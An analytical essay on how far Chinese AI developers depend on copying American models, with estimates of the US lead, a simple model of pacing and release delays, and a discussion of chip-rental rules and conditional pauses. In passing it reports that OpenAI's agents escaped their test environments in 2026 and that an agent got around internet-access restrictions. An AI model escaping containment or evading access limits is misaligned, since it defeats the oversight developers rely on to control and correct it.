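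The other two numbers could also be different. If a doubling were worth 2.5 months, a 16-fold advantage would produce a lead of 10 months and leave only 3.5 months to explain. Alternatively, adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would raise the real gap to 8.5 months and leave 4.5 months to explain. A longer American lead therefore makes distillation look less important, unless the Americans have other advantages besides computing power.

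Besides distillation, the unexplained remainder also includes the effects of published research, hired staff, stolen secrets and Chinese engineers' own improvements. IFP's figure for distillation happens to equal the whole remainder, which would mean that these other influences are small or cancel out.

### Other estimates of the American contribution

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks Chinese developers' lag behind US models could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports his estimate alongside a current lag of three to six months, so losing distillation would add a little less than three to six months. The article doesn't explain how he reached his estimate.

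ChinaTalk estimates the value of all drafting, meaning everything a follower gains from being behind. It puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Besides distillation, the estimate counts stolen secrets, news of promising research methods and falling prices for training material. Leading developers pay a premium for new data sets and reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks), which sellers often offer to others months later for much less. ChinaTalk takes IFP's figure of 6.5 months for distillation and adds a little by judgement, so its agreement with IFP does not independently confirm that figure.

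Epoch AI asked how a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could keep up. It argued that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less computing power more than it helps the rival. If both adopt it and benefit equally, the tenfold difference remains.

Copying ideas passes this test only weakly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But ideas also flow from poor developers to rich ones, especially when the poor ones publish their models. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final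 training runs, so they evidently still need to do their own research despite copying.

Distillation helps the follower catch up, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it is worth a several-fold increase in computing power, but probably less than tenfold. The evidence includes the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the developers had made other improvements too. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, a two- to sixfold gain is equivalent to roughly three to eight months. IFP's own fourfold figure is within the two- to sixfold range, but Epoch calls its evidence patchy.

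### Progress made in China

Some of China's progress clearly came from its own developers. DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with nearly the same score on the Epoch index, 139.3 and 138.7. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power for training, but it considers Grok 3 inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage. OpenAI's o1, which scored higher than R1, used about ten times as much computing power as R1, though Epoch calls its figure for o1 speculative.

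Even the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* acknowledges that DeepSeek's R1 appeared before most American companies had publicly reproduced OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning. It also cites reports that OpenAI had found evidence of improper copying. Both can be true, since DeepSeek did its own research for R1 and may also have copied from OpenAI.

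DeepSeek's inventions include multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already read, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. ChinaTalk agrees that such advances are important, but argues that American developers adopt them too and that American inventions far outnumber them. This is a good reason to doubt that efficiency explains why China is closer to the US than one would expect from its chips. The argument would fail if Chinese companies kept their best methods secret.

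*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without American models. It calls distilled data excellent for giving a model its first reasoning skills, especially when added early in training, but attributes the major gains to reinforcement learning. On this view, distillation saves time at the start of a project, and a company that has already trained several reasoning models needs it less.

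Chinese developers also have substitutes for some of what they now get from Claude. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is fairly harmless work in which a model processes and refines existing data. Many companies' models can do this, although one is usually best. A developer that lost Claude would have to use a slightly worse model, perhaps one from another Chinese company.

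Dependence on US models probably varies by company. Interconnected argues that China's technology giants need distillation much less than startups do because they can train on data from their own services, as Google does with YouTube. It noted that Anthropic had not yet caught any of the giants distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign, which weakens the argument, though a company may distill a great deal without needing to.

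Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, much of this work transfers selected skills to small, cheap models and cannot reproduce everything a leading model does. The review is therefore good evidence of how common distillation is, but weaker evidence about K3 or GLM-5.3, whose developers are trying to match the leading models.

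China's researchers are another explanation for its progress. By one count of papers at the field's main conference, cited by the Hindustan Times, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. 80,000 Hours says a growing number of those who study in China stay there to work. But Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people of Chinese origin also make up more than a third of the top researchers in the United States, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

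American companies also pay far more. Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese developers are about an eighth of the American level. Epoch AI found a smaller difference among junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjustment for local prices. Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in data, since only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and the large Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their data.

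### Whether an imitator can overtake

Some experts now compare Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it, the Hindustan Times reports. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* makes the same argument with an example from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*. A Soviet official gave his engineers a smuggled American microchip and told them to copy it exactly. In Miller's view, this policy condemned the Soviet Union to permanent second place, because the Americans had moved on by the time each copy was ready.

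ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave much the same reason for banning distillation in July 2026, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost. The ban covered only outside models, so ByteDance could still distil its own. The Information, an American publication, reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. If that account is right, the ban is weaker evidence of what ByteDance's leaders think about the technology.

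DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said something similar in July 2024, warning that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. AI Under Heaven also cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. In that case, China depended on an American demonstration that large language models were worth the investment, and no API restriction could have prevented that.

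Chinese equivalents of new American models tend to arrive four to six months later, and that gap has mostly held steady. This looks like imitation, but Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that the two sides' shares of computing power have not changed much either. We can't tell from the gap alone whether Chinese developers are copying American models or working independently with fewer chips.

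Whether the trend lines show China overtaking also depends on the index. On the Epoch index, scaling01 found no point at which Chinese models catch up. On Artificial Analysis' index as it stood in July 2026, they would pass American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. scaling01 trusts the Epoch index more, because Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand, favours agent and short coding tasks, and ignores how hard each test is. His finding for individual companies may also reflect luck, because he picked the two Chinese developers that had improved fastest.

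Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House's claim that a distilled model can't match the full performance of the original. He thinks this was true until early 2026 but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. But that would be a lead in only one skill, which is much less than an overall lead.

The stronger objection to the water-skier comparison is that a company can stop copying once it has caught up. Epoch AI writes that distillation and borrowed ideas can't put a developer in front, but they leave it close enough to take the lead with a smaller breakthrough of its own. Such a breakthrough is more likely to come from a company that can run many experiments, so American companies have an advantage as long as they have more chips. They can also run more copies of their best models to help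 with research. In April 2026 Epoch called this benefit noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

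## What happens to rivals when the leaders slow down

If Chinese developers owe part of their progress to American models, an American slowdown should slow them too. How much it slows them depends on what the Americans hold back. Safety duties, such as testing and reporting, make development more expensive but don't limit how capable the models become. Pacing limits capability, for instance by capping the computing power a company spends on research or restricting its use of AI to automate that research. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public while the developer goes on building the next one.

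A small extra cost, a month without training and a month's wait before release would each leave a Chinese rival in a different position. Sacks doesn't distinguish between these kinds of restraint when he warns that every month counts.

### Safety duties

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 how much safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would reduce the American lead. The tests would cost very little compared with training, but people at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. Alexander allowed another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

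He started from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If every training run costs 2% more, the same budget buys a run 10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times as large as China's.

The loss is easier to judge in time. Alexander takes a tenfold advantage to be worth a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, the extra 2% costs

log₁₀(1.02) × (12 to 24 months) ≈ 0.1 to 0.2 months,

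or three to six days. The Institute for Progress' rate of 3.25 months per doubling gives about three days.

The conclusion would hold even if Alexander were wrong by a lot. Duties that added 10% to training costs would take two weeks to a month off the lead. At the institute's rate, duties that doubled training costs would shorten it by 3.25 months, about half the measured gap.

Alexander's calculation is weakest on delay, because he counts it as money. A 30-day government review like the one in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill might add very little to the cost of a model, but it lasts ten times as long as the three days above. Only the release is late if the developer can use the model internally and train its successor during the review, but the developer loses a month of progress if that work has to stop too. Alexander's figure therefore fits duties that a company can carry out alongside its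 research.

Alexander's figure measures training costs, so it also leaves out the effect of rules for organisations that use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Alexander thinks such rules could discourage small organisations from adopting AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest in applying the technology.

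Chip policy affects the lead much more than safety duties do. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress in which the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling and ten times as much with it. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage from tenfold to about twofold. At the institute's rate for converting computing power into time, that drop would shorten the lead by 7.5 months.

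### How much pacing a lead allows

Amodei says democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. With a lead of about seven months, his limit rules out even one year unless the lead grows, China agrees to slow down too, or Chinese developers slow down because the Americans have. His plan relies on tighter chip controls to extend the lead and eventual global coordination to slow China down too.

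Rivals may also slow down when the leaders do, a possibility that has had less attention. mtslive's *America First* points out that two common claims are hard to reconcile: that Chinese progress comes from copying American models, and that China will race ahead if those models stop improving. The newsletter calls its argument speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones.

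In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make the same distinction more carefully. They ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through means such as distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and the use of American models for research.

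Some of these sources would still help rivals during a slowdown. A smuggled Nvidia chip is just as useful to Moonshot whether or not Anthropic is training a better model. But a follower that has already learned what it can by distilling Claude needs a better Claude to gain more. A prediction of the effect of pacing should therefore count smuggled chips with China's own resources.

ChinaTalk examined two scenarios in December 2026. In the first, American developers limit their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that they would lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of computing power sets a developer back less than the share suggests. In the second, developers hold back finished models for longer,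 and ChinaTalk expects this to preserve their true lead and perhaps widen it.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows what these conclusions depend on. The speeds in it are assumptions, chosen to produce a steady gap of seven months.

Let L be the leader's capability and F the follower's, both in months of progress at the leader's full speed. The leader advances at speed g, which is 1 when it does not hold back. The follower advances at

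h + k(L − F),

where h is the speed it could manage unaided and k is its rate of catching up by copying. The further behind it is, the more it has to copy and the faster it moves. The gap settles where both move at the same speed:

L − F = (g − h) / k.

Suppose the follower could move at half the leader's speed on its own, so h = 0.5. A steady gap of seven months at g = 1 then requires k = 0.5 / 7 ≈ 0.071, which means copying recovers about 7% of the gap each month.

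If the leader slows to g = 0.75, the gap eventually halves to 3.5 months. It shrinks slowly, following

gap after t months = G + (7 − G) × e^(−kt),

where G is the level at which it settles. After a year it is still about five months. The follower never overtakes, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. It overtakes only if g falls below h. At g = 0.25 the follower is faster even without help, and the leader loses its lead in about 15 months.

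Amodei's limit assumes that the follower keeps moving at full speed whatever the leader does. On that assumption, a leader with a seven-month lead would lose it in seven months by stopping completely, or in 28 months by slowing to 75% of full speed.

Copying might instead give Chinese developers a fixed seven months' worth of progress. Suppose that without it they could match the leader's full speed but would be 14 months behind. The gap at full speed is again seven months. If the leader slows, they catch up at the time implied by Amodei's limit. But they cannot overtake the leader by copying, so they move ahead only once their own work has made up the full 14 months.

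| Leader's speed | Follower unaffected: lead lost after | Copying sets the catch-up rate: lead lost after | Copying worth a fixed seven months: follower overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 28 months | Never; gap settles at 3.5 | 56 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | Never; gap shrinks towards zero | 28 months |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 0 | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |

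The difference matters most for a long, mild slowdown. At two-thirds speed, developers reach a capability in three years instead of two, which gives them an extra year for safety work. If copying sets the rate at which the follower catches up, the leader is still 2.7 months ahead at the end of the three years. If copying is worth a fixed seven months, the follower catches up after 21 months but has not overtaken the leader by the end.

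Both versions give a seven-month gap at full speed, so measuring the present gap can't show which is closer to the truth. The Institute for Progress' calculation fits the fixed version better. The Institute derives a 13-month American lead from computing power alone, and that lead would stay at 13 months as long as the ratio of computing power stayed the same, which means the follower would be moving as fast as the leader. ChinaTalk builds on this calculation, so its estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting doesn't show that Chinese developers would be any slower on their own.

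There are reasons to think rivals would be slower, since they would have to discover for themselves the methods they now learn from American models and publications, and they can run fewer experiments. Anthropic, which competes with them, argues that a shortage of computing power limits them and that export-control loopholes and distillation have kept them close. But nobody has measured h, and the result depends heavily on the choice of 0.5. At h = 0.8, leaders who slowed to 0.75 would lose their lead in a little under five years.

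The gap may also have been shrinking before any slowdown. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Using METR's work, Mozilla calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware. With open models 4.4 months behind, they would catch up in about 11 months at those rates, even without an American slowdown. Mozilla promotes open models, its calculation includes American open models, and its data stop at the beginning of September, before the leading developers introduced their main defences against distillation. Still, if rivals were already gaining, the leaders would have less room to slow down than the table suggests.

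### How a cap on computing power becomes a slowdown

The speeds in the table are hard to relate to a rule a government could write, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers a way to do so. He defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power developers use for it, while they continue to sell AI services. He argues that the United States can do this without losing its lead because its main advantage is having nine times as much computing power as China, which China would need years to match.

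Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because researchers can't split every problem into experiments that run at the same time.

These two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. A developer that gave up half its research computing would then keep about 70% of its speed. It would have to give up more than 90% to slow to a quarter of its original speed. A cap would therefore have an effect between those in the first two rows of the table, unless it was extremely strict.

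How much a cap on research computing shortens the American lead depends on the cap's form as well as its size. Halving each developer's research computing would shorten the lead once, by 3.25 months at the Institute for Progress' rate. Freezing research computing at its present amount would shorten the lead by another 3.25 months every time Chinese developers doubled theirs, so a freeze needs an end date or a way to raise the cap.

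Parrack suggests that American developers could set their research computing at twice China's and use the rest of their computing for safety, security and customers. This would be a good rule if someone could reliably measure China's research computing. An underestimate would make American developers slow down more than they intended.

He also argues that pacing might not slow a developer overall if it prevents accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, and the pauses and cancelled release that followed set the company back by weeks to months. His argument is plausible for a small reduction in speed, but it can't justify a large one, because a developer working at half speed for two years loses far more time than OpenAI did.

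### Release delays

A release delay changes what the follower can copy. Suppose the leader keeps working at full speed but publishes each model d months later than it could. The follower learns from the published models and eventually settles seven months behind those. Because they are themselves d months old, the true gap becomes

7 + d.

ChinaTalk gives an example with similar results. If distillation and the other benefits of following are worth about six months, and American developers hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between each side's best public models might then hardly change.

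Reaching that balance would take time, and the transition would look alarming. In the illustrative model, suppose American developers release nothing new for six months. The gap between public models falls from seven months to about two, so China appears to have almost caught up. Meanwhile, the true gap grows from seven months to about eight, because Chinese developers have been learning from ageing models. After releases resume on the later schedule, the public gap gradually returns to seven months and the true gap approaches 13.

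The market and capability versions of the race argument have different implications for release delays. A company choosing between Claude and Kimi compares the models it can buy, so a developer that delays a release would lose some customers during the wait. But judging which country is first to build the most powerful systems also requires counting the models that companies have built and not released.

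A long delay gains less if copying moves Chinese developers ahead by only a fixed seven months. Once American developers have held their models back for seven months, further delay doesn't set Chinese developers back any more, and the true gap stops growing at 14 months.

ChinaTalk notes that delaying releases does not slow AI development, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. OpenAI's agents got out during testing, before the models that ran them were released, so a longer delay would not have stopped them. Delays help more against misuse by customers. To reduce the risks inside a company, a government would need to limit internal work or monitor it closely, perhaps through the embedded outside evaluators that Amodei proposes.

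### Slowdowns that have already happened

No government has deliberately slowed frontier AI development, so the evidence comes from periods when it slowed for other reasons. The longest followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so for about a year progress was little more than half as fast as it later became. Chinese developers did not take the lead during that year.

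One would expect this if they depended on American progress, but they had other problems at the time. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the country's generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals. The United States also cut chip exports to China sharply that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. The American slowdown, the regulatory delays and the chip cuts overlapped, so the episode can't show what any one of them would have done alone.

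On 12 June 2026 a Commerce Department order interrupted access to Fable 5, the best American model. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Chinese releases continued, but Z.ai had finished GLM-5.2 before the order, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

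The model suggests that such a suspension should matter little. If Fable 5 was three months of progress ahead of the next-best public model, losing it for 19 days would have set the follower back about four days, too little to see in benchmark results.

A Chinese blogger draws a different lesson from the summer's releases. In a post translated in ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, the blogger observes that Chinese models with scores approaching Fable 5's appeared only after Anthropic released it. That order fits the idea that Chinese developers follow American ones, but Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5 before launching K3. The models could have appeared in the same order if Chinese developers were already working on similar ones.

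OpenAI slowed itself down later that summer. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, stopped more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. A reader replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) puts the model's score on Epoch's index at 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded that score on 23 April, so Moonshot was therefore six months behind, close to the usual gap.

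Frontier models, however, kept improving during OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so Chinese developers still had new models to study and a higher level to reach. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of about a month would be safe even without China's participation if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all took part. That seems right under any version of the model, since even a complete stop for a month would shorten the lead by at most a month. A pause by only one of the three would neither help nor hinder Chinese developers much, because they could copy the other two.

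### The chip-rental rule and the defences against copying

The best natural test began in autumn 2026, when Chinese developers started getting less help, although American developers did not slow down. In September and October, American developers made their models harder to distill. The Commerce Department's rule on renting out advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November, then limited another source of Chinese progress.

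Chinese companies had been training models in data centres abroad that contain chips they cannot buy at home. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that guidance dated 1 December requires some operators already serving these companies to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The US Commerce Department will decide case by case, so how much computing China will lose is uncertain.

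Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites the Institute for Progress, which estimates that rented access abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI and smuggled chips another fifth. By the institute's rate, losing the rented quarter would put Chinese developers about 1.3 months further behind. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to 2.8 months, which would offset most of the time American developers would lose by halving their research computing.

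According to VOA, Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due that month, was late, and one source said the new American restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow.

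These reports don't show how much of the delay comes from the chip rule and how much from the defences against distillation. Zhipu's schedule slipped within days of the rule, but its staff had already had less access to Claude's reasoning for weeks. The reports also rely partly on unnamed sources, and a company can avoid admitting its own problems by blaming Washington for a late model.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that losing distilled data would first hurt the smaller updates between flagship models, because developers use such data to refine a model they have already trained. He said losing rented chips would mainly hurt the long initial training runs behind the flagships. Weak updates would therefore suggest a loss of distilled data, while late flagships alongside normal updates would suggest a loss of chips. GLM-5.5's delay looks more like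 a chip problem by that test, but one late model is not enough to establish the cause.

In the illustrative model, the defences lower k and the chip rule lowers h. If the defences halved k, the gap would eventually double to 14 months, but it would grow by only about 1.4 months in the first half-year. That growth would hardly show up before spring 2027, even in an accurate index. The result would help in judging pacing, because a large effect would mean that Chinese developers depend on a supply of new American models.

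The chip rule will probably affect developers unequally. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than others. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, while the startups are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Middlemen might find computing power to rent in Japan or Kazakhstan. Chinese developers could therefore fall further behind on average while the best-supplied company stays close to the frontier.

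### If AI does the research

AI systems now help to build their successors. This is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down, and it is also the most serious objection to slowing down alone. A developer with better models can do research faster and so produce still better models. In the illustrative model, g would rise with L, and a lead would grow by itself. A country that slowed down just before this process began to accelerate would lose more than the months it spent waiting.

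The follower's research speeds up too. Once Chinese models are good enough to automate much of that research, Chinese developers have less need of American examples, and h rises. The danger would be greatest if American rules restricted automated research while Chinese developers used it freely. A leader's speed of 0.75 that was safe at h = 0.5 could then fall below the follower's own speed.

Parrack answers that automated researchers run on chips, so the country with more chips can run more of them. This is a good reason to expect an American advantage at equal capability, but only if the Americans may use enough of their chips for research, which a strict cap would prevent. A country that adopts such a cap must be ready to loosen it quickly when Chinese research accelerates, and it may not learn of the acceleration in time.

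Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. His 3.5-to-1 ratio compares single developers, so if the leading Chinese developer held a quarter of China's computing power, the leading American developer would have slightly less than all of China. A pooled Chinese project could then do research faster than any one American company. Chinese authorities have made no concerted move to pool computing so far, but an American slowdown would give them more time to do so.

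### Chinese chips and stolen models

Even without automated research, h will rise if China makes more and better chips. VOA reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors. Mint reports that Alibaba plans to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Triolo says China still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Alexander expected China to need until the 2030s to solve its chip shortage.

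A slowdown is therefore safer if it happens soon and ends before China has many more chips. That conflicts with the earlier result that a mild slowdown can last indefinitely as long as the leader stays faster than h. As h rises, a pace that is safe in 2027 may be too slow in 2030, and American export controls would affect how soon that happens.

Theft could end the lead much sooner. If a rival stole the weights of the leader's best model, L − F would fall to zero however fast either side was moving. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals an American model. According to the reply to Abu Baker, the theft cuts China's lag from about six months to about two, and China stays behind because it lacks computing power.

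In the illustrative model, a leader that returns to full speed after a theft rebuilds a gap of about four months within a year, compared with only two months at a speed of 0.75. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a state, and he would use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. A faster pace would not protect the weights either and, if anything, would keep producing more valuable files to steal.

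Release delays depend most on security, because their benefit comes from keeping models hidden from rivals. A longer delay also leaves more time for someone to steal a model before its release. Without much better protection, a theft could erase a true 13-month gap overnight.

### Restraint that nobody returns

A country or company that slows down alone needs a plan in case others don't follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which a leading developer stops its work on capabilities, moves its researchers to safety and products, and starts training again if its competitors carry on. Irving was replying to Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses, and he thinks Alexander's objections apply only to a pause with no provision for resuming.

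The effect of a trial pause on the American lead depends on how copying works. Suppose all the leading American developers stop for three months and Chinese developers do not. If copying determines how fast the Chinese developers catch up, the gap falls from seven months to 4.3, then recovers to nearly six within a year of restarting. If copying instead gives them a fixed gain, the gap falls to four months and stays there. The Americans remain ahead in both cases, so a short pause would not by itself lose them the lead.

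Deciding when the trial has failed is harder. Irving himself warns that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which they are not used to doing. A Chinese developer might go quiet because it had paused, was short of chips or was training in secret. The American companies would be losing money while they waited, which would give them a strong reason to decide quickly that their rivals had not paused.

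Early Chinese reactions to the idea of pacing were hostile. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik based on the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Another commentator called the safety argument cover for protecting investors. State media choose such voices carefully, so the article shows how Beijing was willing to have the proposal presented, but it is weak evidence of what China's government would do if the Americans slowed down.

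Amodei's combination of proposals gives these critics something to cite. He asks for tighter chip controls and measures against distillation so that the United States can slow down without falling behind, and a Chinese official could reasonably see this as a plan to hold China back. The same controls could make China's agreement less necessary, because they lower both h and k. Alexander, however, notes that China has its own debate about whether it can prioritize safety without falling behind, and thinks American restraint might strengthen the people there who want more of it. American officials could test this more easily with a slowdown that Chinese developers could verify than with one that consisted mainly of keeping models secret.
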